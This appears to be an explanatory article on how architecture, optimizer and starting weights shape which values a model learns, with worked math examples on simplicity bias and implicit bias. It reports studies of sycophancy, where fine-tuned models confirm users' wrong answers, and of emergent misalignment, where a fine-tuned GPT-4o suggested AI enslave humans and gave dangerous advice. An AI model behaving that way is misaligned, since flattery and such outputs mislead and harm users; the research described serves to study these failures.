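# Architecture, optimizer or data: what decides how a model's trained values generalize

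## Why training data does not settle a model's values

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use training examples to teach their models skills and also values, such as being honest or refusing to help with a crime. No set of examples covers every situation a model will meet in use, and many ways of behaving fit all the examples but differ elsewhere. Something besides the examples must therefore determine which one the model learns. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias. Its possible sources include the network's structure, the procedure that adjusts the network, its state at the start of training and the training objective.

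A small arithmetic dataset that Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built in 2025 illustrates the problem. Its questions are about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some examples, the user asks for a solution. In the rest, the user proposes a correct answer and asks the assistant to confirm it. For example, the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. If the user proposes 6, an assistant that confirms only true answers will agree, and so will an assistant that agrees with whatever the user believes. The two assistants would respond differently if the user proposed a wrong answer, such as 8, but the dataset contains no such examples.

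Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on this data. The model became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. Researchers call this sycophancy. It also appeared on other mathematics and, more weakly, on questions about capital cities and medicine. Its strength varied widely between repeated runs of the same training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used an adapted version of the dataset and again obtained a sycophantic model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reuses the problems in three tests, where the user proposes no answer, a correct answer or a wrong answer, and only the test with a wrong answer can distinguish honesty from agreement.

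*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to moral preferences. Its examples show a user who always prefers, for instance, a formally worded option that avoids harm to an informally worded one that serves justice. The test then swaps the styles and asks which option the user would choose. Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases and the style in the rest, while chance would give 50%. The examples were in the prompt and did not change the models, so the result reflects preferences the models had already acquired. The test is deliberately hard, because each value always appears with the same style in the examples, and predicting from style is sometimes reasonable. Still, explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the rate only to 33%.

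### The ingredients of training

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture is the fixed form of the formula, and it determines what function each setting of the weights computes. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which suits it to patterns that can appear anywhere. A multilayer perceptron connects every input to every unit of the next layer, with no built-in assumption that the same pattern can appear in different places. LLMs use an architecture called the transformer, in which one position in a text can draw directly on distant ones.

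The training objective is the quantity that training improves. It may be the likelihood of example answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, or a reward for the model's own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Researchers usually write it as a loss L, which is better when lower. The optimizer is the rule that turns the loss into changes of the weights. In its simplest form, gradient descent, it computes the gradient ∇L(w), which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each weight, and takes a small step the other way:

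w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η scales each update to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Adam uses running averages of past gradients to give each weight its own step size, and Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has a similar size in every direction. Two optimizers can therefore produce different weights from the same objective and data.

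Every optimizer needs starting weights, which are random numbers for a new network. LLM developers first pretrain the network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, starting from the pretrained weights, on a smaller dataset meant to shape its behaviour, such as the divisor problems. Starting weights can matter a great deal. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples when it started from specially prepared weights, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from random ones.

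Many fine-tuning experiments freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 32, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 262,000. Because LoRA restricts the changes that fine-tuning can make, a finding obtained with it may not hold when all the weights are trained.

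Bencomo and colleagues define inductive bias broadly, as the factors other than the data that influence the solution a network finds. For questions about values, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. Under either definition, what counts as data and what counts as bias depends on the stage of training. Pretraining documents are data during pretraining, but they are part of the bias during fine-tuning because they then act only through the starting weights.

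### The question stated formally

In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) study a small case in which a network's input is seven binary digits and its output is one binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38), where a function specifies the output for every input. If a training set gave the output for half of the inputs, 2^64 functions (more than 10^19) would still fit it perfectly.

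The parameter-function map M assigns to each setting of the weights w the function that it computes, and many settings give the same function. Suppose someone draws the weights at random from a distribution p(w), without any training. The probability of obtaining f is then

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the weights w compute f and 0 if they do not. P(f) is in effect the share of weight space that f occupies. If one keeps only the draws that fit S without error, Bayes' rule gives

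P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits, and zero for the others. P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. No optimizer enters this formula. Actual training defines another distribution, P_SGD(f | S), the probability that SGD ends at f when it runs until it makes no errors on S. Chance comes in through the random starting weights and the random order of the examples.

P(f | S) is the probability that training on S ends at f, for a given architecture, optimizer, objective and distribution of starting weights. An experimenter can measure one ingredient's influence by replacing it, holding S and the other ingredients fixed, and checking whether P(f | S) changes. If SGD and Adam produced sycophantic models equally often from the divisor problems, the choice between them would not matter to that outcome, though it might in a different architecture. Because one ingredient's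 influence can depend on the others, there may be no single way to divide credit among them.

Nobody can list all the functions an LLM could learn, so researchers group trained models by their behaviour on test prompts and estimate how often training produces a model in a given group, such as the models that confirm wrong answers. These estimates need to separate variation in one model's answers to the same prompt from variation between models produced by the same training. Separating them requires repeated training runs, because a 20% rate of bad answers could mean that every run yields a model that answers badly a fifth of the time, or that one run in five yields a model that always answers badly.

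### Values as choices under conflict

To group models by their values, researchers need a definition of value that they can test by observing behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from Milton Rokeach's account of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. It treats a value as a function from a situation to a recommended action. Each test scenario offers exactly two actions, each recommended by a different value. The model's choice shows which value took precedence, and averaging over many scenarios gives each value a score between 0 and 1.

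This definition implies nothing about inner experience. It also explains why the divisor problems failed to teach honesty. The honest reply is also the agreeable one in every example, so no amount of similar data would separate the two values. The scores also have a weakness, because they are averages that depend on the choice of scenarios. A model that is candid about capital cities but flatters its users about arithmetic can have the same score as one that is moderately honest about both.

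### The emergent misalignment experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task had changed its behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did.

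Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly or what it would ask for if it had one wish. It did so about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The 20% comes from eight questions, and Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that these were picked after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

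Two control datasets help to locate the cause. One contained secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but reworded the requests so that the user wanted it for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither produced the effect. The educational control is more informative because it changed only the apparent reason for writing the insecure code. That evidence was weakened by a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), in which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts.

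At least three functions fit the 6,000 examples. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, another is harmful everywhere, and a third is harmful wherever a prompt resembles the training prompts. GPT-4o matched none of them exactly, since only a minority of its answers to the unrelated questions were harmful. The controls changed the training data, so they show that its content matters, but they cannot explain why this dataset moved GPT-4o towards broad harm when a narrower change would have fitted just as well.

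Testing whether data alone determines a model's values requires keeping the data fixed and changing something else. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to models saved at different points of pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule. They found no schedule that meaningfully reduced misalignment while fitting the data equally well. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently across random seeds in only two of twelve open models.

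Researchers disagree about what the altered model has learned. One independent replication gives a rival reading in its title, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model proposed making kindness mandatory, which is odd but hardly malicious. The measured rate of misalignment therefore depends on what a grader counts as misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI under a strict rule that counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere wish for more power. Because the effect appeared even under this rule, it is hard to dismiss all of it as unfiltered output.

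### Three questions about generalization

Much of deep learning theory is about why networks generalize at all. A network with more weights than training examples could memorize its training set and fail on everything else, yet large networks often do well on new examples of the same kind. Researchers usually measure generalization by the error on a test set from the same source as the training data.

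Accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data cannot show which of two rules a network has learned if both fit that data well. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. A model can tell good reviews from bad ones by reading the opinion or by checking for ambiance, and either method would score well on a test set from the same source. To expose the difference, Wichers and colleagues had to reverse the correlation in their test data, and the model trained on the skewed reviews lost accuracy.

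Training data also does not settle how far a value extends. Knowing that Gemma learned to agree with users about divisors is not enough to predict what it will do out-of-domain, that is, in kinds of situations the fine-tuning data did not cover. A model could agree with users' false claims about arithmetic but correct their false claims about geography. Azarbal and colleagues found evidence of such boundaries. When they added examples in which the assistant rejects false claims about capital cities, the model still confirmed wrong divisors. Only in-domain corrections, on divisor problems themselves, prevented this.

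A good theory of why networks generalize could therefore fail to explain how their values extend to new cases. Suppose networks have low test error because they prefer simple functions. To predict whether a model will learn agreement or honesty, we would still need to know which is simpler, and that depends on the measure of complexity and the starting weights. Agreement requires no arithmetic, but a pretrained model may already be able to do arithmetic, in which case checking the answer adds little complexity. Ordinary performance figures do not settle the question either. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds reached nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy in generalizing from one fine-tuning task ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

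## How an architecture favours some functions before any training

Before any training, an architecture makes some functions much more likely than others, because its parameter-function map sends a great many weight settings to some functions and very few or none to others. Drawing weights at random therefore does not draw functions uniformly at random. The difference is visible in a network small enough for its weight settings to be counted by hand.

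### A worked example with 27 settings

Take a single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. The weights w1 and w2 and the offset b can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. With four possible inputs there are 16 possible functions.

If b = −1, the sum exceeds 0 only when both weights and both inputs are 1. Eight of the nine settings with this offset compute "always 0", and the ninth computes "x1 and x2". If b = 0, the four settings with no positive weight compute "always 0", and the other five each compute a different function. If b = 1, the four settings with no negative weight compute "always 1", and the other five each compute a different function. In total, 12 settings compute "always 0", 4 compute "always 1", and the remaining 11 each compute a different function.

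The remaining three functions have none. Whatever its weights, a single unit of this kind cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when the inputs differ, or its opposite. The third, "not both", only needs a larger offset, such as b = 2.

Now suppose the training data are (0,0)→0 and (1,0)→0. Fifteen settings fit, and they compute four functions:

| Function | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Settings |
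|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 and not x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The data do not cover the input (0,1), but 13 of the 15 settings that fit the data output 0 there, so a setting picked uniformly from the 15 outputs 0 with probability 87%. Picking uniformly among the four functions would give 50%. No optimizer is involved, so the difference comes entirely from the map from settings to functions and the choice of a uniform distribution over settings.

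Simplicity does not fully explain these counts. "Always 0" and "always 1" are equally simple, but "always 0" has three times as many settings because the unit outputs 0 when the sum is exactly 0. If the weights came from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero, such ties would almost never occur and the two functions would be equally likely.

### Random sampling in larger networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did the same count by sampling in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Each hidden unit applied an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to its weighted sum. They used the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. They drew up to ten billion settings and recorded how often each of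 the 2^128 possible functions appeared.

If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and probably none would appear twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. Extending the curve to the rarest functions gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple in a specific sense. One can write a function as the string of its 128 outputs and measure how well a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, shortens it. A string of zeros compresses well and an irregular string hardly at all. With K(f) for this measure of complexity, the frequencies were consistent with the bound

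P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + c)

where a and c depend on the map but not on f. The largest probability a function can have therefore falls exponentially as its complexity rises. The bound comes from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, and it does not prove that a given map is biased. Nor does it guarantee that every simple function is common. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and they regard none of the measures as fundamental.

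This experiment left open whether the bias causes good generalization, because the bias is hard to vary in ReLU networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied it in a ten-layer network that used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution and changed its standard deviation, σ_w. When σ_w is high, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple functions weakens.

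They trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the chaotic network (σ_w = 8) made far more mistakes, so training had not removed the difference between the two. On very complex targets, both did poorly.

The chaotic network still favoured simplicity, with its simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to make a simple function the likely result, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each function falls with K at about the same rate, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At σ_w = 8, the probability falls more slowly, so the network is most likely to compute a complex function.

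The two conditions used the same architecture, and only the distribution of starting weights changed. The bias therefore depends on both the architecture and the distribution over its weights. This matters less for ReLU networks, because Mingard and colleagues found that σ_w barely affects their bias. It takes separate experiments to measure how closely SGD follows the probabilities from random sampling.

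### Changing the activation function changes the bias

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues compared network components by giving many small architectures random weights and measuring how rapidly the output varied with the input, along with two other forms of complexity. Almost all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. The number of units in a layer had no effect.

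Transformers use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both favoured simplicity, whereas multiplying internal values together, as attention does, favoured complexity. In an untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replacing the default activation function with tanh or sine produced less repetitive sequences, while ReLU produced more repetitive ones.

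One of Teney and colleagues' experiments with trained networks resembles the divisor problems. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and the correct output rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could fit the data by reading either. They changed which of these two rules the networks learned from the same data by varying one part of the architecture, a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, a small constant made networks rely on the colour, the simpler cue. An intermediate constant gave the best accuracy on the digit, and larger ones reduced it again.

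A bias towards simplicity is not always useful. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the activation function that generalized best on each dataset. For image classification, starting from ReLU, it found curves close to those already in use. For numerical prediction and tabular data, it found irregular curves that produced more complex functions and higher accuracy. On one image dataset, networks with the same measured complexity had different accuracies, so the measure does not fully explain accuracy.

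Teney, Jiang and colleagues followed up with more than 6,000 language models of at most 120 million parameters in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026). They found that the activation function ReLU worked better for mathematics, while GELU, a smooth variant of it, worked better for ordinary language and code. Activation functions tuned on mathematics performed poorly on language. The study measured how well the models predicted text and answered mathematics questions, so it is not evidence that the activation function affects a model's values.

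What counts as simple also differs between architectures. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) trained networks to separate two concentric circles lying in a plane within a high-dimensional space. Multilayer perceptrons learned the task however the plane was oriented. ResNet18, a larger convolutional network for images, generalized in some orientations but usually failed in randomly chosen ones. Rotating the plane does not make the circles more complicated, so a single measure of complexity for all architectures could not predict this result.

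### The deep lifts theorem

These experiments suggest that the map alone could produce good generalization, and Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that it can, under certain assumptions. They consider a ReLU network with D layers of W units, whose weights lie between −M and M, where M is at least 1. Their learning rule selects uniformly at random from all weight settings that match n training examples to within a tolerance τ, without regard to simplicity.

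The theorem assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from one distribution over a bounded region, and that the labels are the exact values of a target function f. It also assumes that some smaller ReLU network, with d layers of w units and weights in the same range, stays within τ/2 of f on every input that can occur. Here w is less than W, and d is at most D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the randomly chosen network is wrong by more than τ on less than a share t of new inputs from the same distribution, where

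t = [C·w·W·D·log q + log(1/δ)] / n

The constant C depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and log q is at most proportional to d + 2, up to logarithmic factors. The error therefore shrinks roughly as wdWD/n.

For example, a network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about nine million weights. If a network with three layers of ten units explains the data, wdWD is 300,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee becomes useful when the number of examples, n, is well above 300,000, which is far below the number of weights.

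The proof compares two volumes of weight space. The first contains copies of the small network inside the large one, which Madhow and Wang call deep lifts. In each layer, w units reproduce the small network, with weights close to its own. The other W − w units receive strongly negative offsets and only weak input from the reproducing units, so their ReLUs output 0. The weights leading out of these other units therefore have no effect and can take any value between −M and M. Of the roughly W² weights in a layer, only about wW are constrained, or wWD in the whole network. If each of these must stay within a fraction 1/q of its range, the copies fill at least q^(−wWD) of the space.

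The second volume contains the bad networks that fit the examples. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs matches all n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is no more than e^(−tn). On average, bad networks that fit therefore take up at most e^(−tn) of the space. The chance of choosing one is at most the ratio of the two volumes, q^(wWD)·e^(−tn), which falls to δ when t reaches the value in the theorem. q depends on the depth d because small errors in the weights can grow as they pass through the small network's layers, so a deeper network's weights must be copied more precisely.

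Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could feasibly run this learning rule. They chose it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer, and they extend the result to cases where some labels are wrong. The theorem also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which is a more serious restriction when the question is about values. It therefore gives no reason to expect that training on the divisor problems would produce honesty rather than agreement.

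### Transformers favour functions with low sensitivity

Much of the theory about transformers uses a measure called sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a string of n bits is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2^n strings. Parity, which records whether the number of 1s is even, has the maximum average sensitivity, n, because flipping any bit changes the output. A function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, and a majority vote has an average sensitivity of about √n. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that measures of sensitivity are mathematically related to other measures of complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree.

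Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the bias to the interaction between attention and layer normalization. Attention averages over positions, so one symbol in a long input typically has little influence on the result. Layer normalization can amplify this influence when the activations vary little, because it divides them by their spread. To compute parity on long inputs, a transformer needs increasingly large weights or strong amplification, and such amplification requires finely balanced weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long inputs, tiny random changes to the weights usually destroy the amplification. Highly sensitive functions therefore occupy isolated points in weight space, and random weights are unlikely to produce them.

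The bias also appears after training. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across all the inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap was larger with less data. This bias can prevent a model from learning the right rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on inputs with random errors often fail to recover the true function, because the best predictor for the noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true one.

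Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, strengthened the theoretical result by proving that, once inputs are long enough, almost every transformer with random weights has many input strings for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. Parity and copying the first bit have no such strings, even though copying the first bit has an average sensitivity of only 1. Both functions therefore have zero probability under random weights at sufficient length. Yet the transformers they trained learned to copy the first bit reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem describes the limit of long inputs, and practical inputs may be too short for it to apply.

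The bias also depends on whether a transformer writes out intermediate steps. If it writes down a running parity after each bit, every step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step then stays bounded, and in experiments they found no sign of the usual difficulty even at lengths of around 300. A rule that is hard to compute in one pass may therefore be easy for a model that writes out its reasoning.

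### What "simple" could mean for a value

In the 27-setting unit, honesty and flattery are equally simple, so a preference for simpler functions does not favour either one. Let x1 be 1 if a claim is true, let x2 be 1 if the user believes it, and let an output of 1 mean that the assistant confirms it. Honesty is then the function x1, and flattery is the function x2. Each function has exactly one setting that produces it, an average sensitivity of 1 and an equally short formula. Swapping the names of the inputs turns one function into the other.

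The divisor data correspond to the single example (1,1)→1, in which the claim is true and the user believes it. Ten settings fit this example, and seven of them confirm a false claim that the user believes. Four of those seven confirm everything, so the majority need not reflect a bias towards flattery. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice to let an output of 1 mean "confirm". If it means "reject" instead, 17 settings fit and 15 of them confirm the false claim. The recoding changes neither value, but it raises the share of settings that give the flattering reply from 70% to 88%.

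Real conversations break the symmetry between the inputs, but whether honesty or agreement is less sensitive depends on which changes to the input one counts. A prompt may state what the user believes, while the truth has to be worked out. In the question about 48 and 18, changing 18 to 19 makes the proposed answer of 6 wrong. An honest reply then has to change but an agreeable one does not, so agreement is less sensitive to the numbers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and mentions a guess, changing only the guess changes the flattering answer every time. The honest answer is always Canberra, so honesty is less sensitive to the guess.

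Defining simplicity as the length of the shortest description does not remove the problem, because that length depends on the language used. Changing the language alters the length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for very long descriptions but can change which of two short rules counts as simpler. For a pretrained model, the relevant language is arguably the concepts it has already learned, which a table of a function's outputs does not include. The local learning coefficient instead measures complexity from the shape of the loss around a particular setting of the weights.

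The same difficulty affects predictions about how far a value will extend. A model that already handles arithmetic and geography separately may need two changes to become honest in both. A bias towards short rules therefore might not favour honesty everywhere, even though "be honest" is a shorter rule than "be honest except about divisors". Gemma did not carry corrections about capital cities over to divisors, which fits the need for two changes better than a bias towards values that apply everywhere.

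## How an optimizer chooses among solutions that fit, and why the architecture changes its choice

The counts in the 27-setting unit gave equal probability to every setting that fits the data. Training instead starts at one point in weight space and follows a path, and the optimizer determines which of the fitting solutions the path reaches. Researchers call the resulting preference implicit bias because it comes from the path rather than from a term in the loss. Most of the exact results concern linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Even in these models, the solution an optimizer reaches can depend on how the architecture builds that sum.

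### Update rules as steepest descent

With g standing for the gradient, gradient descent and SGD both follow the rule

w_new = w − η g

Sign descent keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount η, however small its gradient:

w_new = w − η sign(g)

Adam is a close relative. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and updates each weight by

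w_new = w − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If both averages cover only the current gradient and ε is 0, then m/√v is g/|g|, which is the sign of g. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, note that Adam's first step is therefore always a step of sign descent. Later steps differ because the two averages look back over different periods.

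Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any gradient matrix G can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions of unit length. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which give the strength of G along each pair of directions. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

W_new = W − η U Vᵀ

In practice, Muon applies this rule to a running average of gradients and only approximates U Vᵀ. The exact version without the running average is called spectral descent.

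The three rules can differ greatly on the same gradient. If G has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), its singular values are 4 and 2. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to G, and sign descent changes all four by the same amount. Muon changes only the two weights on the diagonal, because U Vᵀ is the identity matrix here.

In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Bernstein and Newhouse show that all three rules are steepest descent, with different measures of the length of a step. Steepest descent chooses the step Δ that minimizes

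g·Δ + (λ/2) ‖Δ‖²

The first term is the predicted change in the loss. The second penalizes long steps, and λ sets how heavily. If the norm ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length, the best step points directly against the gradient. If the norm is the size of the largest coordinate (the max-norm), moving one weight less than the others doesn't reduce the penalty, so every weight moves by the same amount and the result is sign descent. If the norm is a matrix's largest singular value (the spectral norm), the same reasoning applies to the singular values and gives spectral descent.

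### One equation, two optimizers and two architectures

Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example, with input (2, 1) and output 1. It fits the example whenever

2·w1 + w2 = 1

and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. They disagree about the new input (0, 1), for which the prediction is simply w2. The divisor problems have a similar structure, because two features occur together in training and the test presents one of them without the other.

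The squared loss ½r², where r = 2·w1 + w2 − 1 is the error, has gradient (2r, r). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore moves along (2, 1) and stops at (0.4, 0.2). Sign descent raises both weights equally and reaches (1/3, 1/3), provided its steps become small enough not to overshoot.

We can change the architecture by setting w1 = u1² and w2 = u2² and training u1 and u2 instead. Now w1 and w2 can't be negative, but the model can still represent both solutions above. The gradients with respect to u1 and u2 are 4r·u1 and 2r·u2. These are zero when u1 and u2 are zero, so training has to start slightly away from zero, for example at u1 = u2 = 0.01.

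Under gradient descent with very small steps, u1 grows at twice the percentage rate of u2, so by the time u2 has grown tenfold, u1 has grown a hundredfold. Growth in the first weight therefore removes almost all the error before the second has grown much, and training ends near w = (0.496, 0.007). Smaller starting values bring the result closer to (0.5, 0). Sign descent ignores the sizes of the gradients, so it raises u1 and u2 equally and again reaches w = (1/3, 1/3).

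| Predictions for the input (0, 1) | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Training w directly | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Training u, with w = u² | about 0 | 0.33 |

The architecture changes the prediction under gradient descent but not under sign descent, so the effects of architecture and optimizer do not add. Moving from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one raises the prediction by 0.13. If we change the optimizer first, that change produces the whole rise, and changing the architecture then has no effect. If we change the architecture first, the prediction falls by 0.20, and changing the optimizer then raises it by 0.33. Neither order is more correct, so no fixed share of the result belongs to the architecture.

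The pattern depends on which norm each optimizer favors keeping small. Among all the solutions, (0.4, 0.2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, (1/3, 1/3) has the smallest max-norm, and (0.5, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, |w1| + |w2|. Gradient descent favors a small Euclidean norm in the values it trains. When w = u², the squared Euclidean norm of u equals w1 + w2, so gradient descent on u favors a small sum w1 + w2 instead of a small Euclidean norm of w. Sign descent favors a small max-norm of w whether it trains w or u, because the max-norm of u is the square root of the max-norm of w.

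Different combinations of optimizer and architecture can also produce the same solution, so the solution alone is not enough to identify either one. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, is steepest descent with step size measured by the sum of absolute values. When it trains w directly, it raises only w1 and ends at (0.5, 0), the same solution that gradient descent tends toward when it trains u from small initial values.

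The correspondence between optimizers and smallest norms does not hold in general. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss always reaches the fitting solution closest to its starting weights in Euclidean distance. This is because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in those directions. They found no comparable general rule for steepest descent under other norms. In one of their examples, with two training examples and three weights, the solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps it was not the one closest to the starting weights in the optimizer's own norm.

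Starting weights can matter as much as the optimizer. If gradient descent trains u from u1 = 0.0001 and u2 = 0.1, the second weight starts so much larger that it alone removes almost all the error. The prediction for (0, 1) is then close to 1 instead of 0. Sign descent from the same start gives 0.41, compared with 0.33 from an equal start. A claim about the bias of gradient descent in this architecture is therefore incomplete without the starting weights.

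### Factorizing a matrix favours low rank

Replacing each weight with a square is a simple case of factorization, which has large effects when applied to matrices. Suppose a model has a square weight matrix W that must fit a few linear measurements, such as the values of some of its entries. We can train W directly, or write W = U Vᵀ and train U and V, two matrices of the same size as W. The factorized model is equivalent to a two-layer network without activation functions. Both models can represent the same matrices, so any difference in the result comes from how the weights produce W.

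With squared loss and W starting at zero, gradient descent on W finds the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the Euclidean norm of all the entries. Gradient descent on the factors instead tends towards solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. These solutions often have few nonzero singular values, so they have low rank and their rows are all combinations of a few patterns. If the true matrix has low rank, the factorized model can therefore recover it from far fewer measurements than the matrix has entries.

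The guarantees need strong assumptions. For the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on the factors reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if both the starting weights and the steps are infinitesimally small. Li and colleagues then proved it under an additional condition on the measurements, the restricted isometry property. With ordinary starting weights and steps, the preference is only approximate.

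For the exponential loss, used in classification, Gunasekar and colleagues prove a result that does not require the weights to start out tiny. It applies to symmetric factorizations, W = U Uᵀ, and assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. It guarantees only a stationary point of the corresponding norm problem, where small changes bring no first-order improvement but a better solution may exist.

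### Learning order in linear networks

Low rank is easier to understand by following a two-layer linear network through training. The correlations between its inputs and outputs form a matrix. Each component of this matrix is a pattern linking inputs to outputs, and its singular value s measures the pattern's strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares how two optimizers learn these components from small initial weights. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, learns them one at a time from strongest to weakest, each in a time proportional to 1/s. Spectral descent learns them all at the same speed, each in a time proportional to √s, so the weakest finish first.

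Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give explicit equations. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the starting weights line up with the components, and that the two layers start with equal strength. If θ is the strength the network has learned so far for a component of strength s, then

gradient flow: dθ/dt = θ (s − θ)

spectral flow: dθ/dt = √θ until θ reaches s

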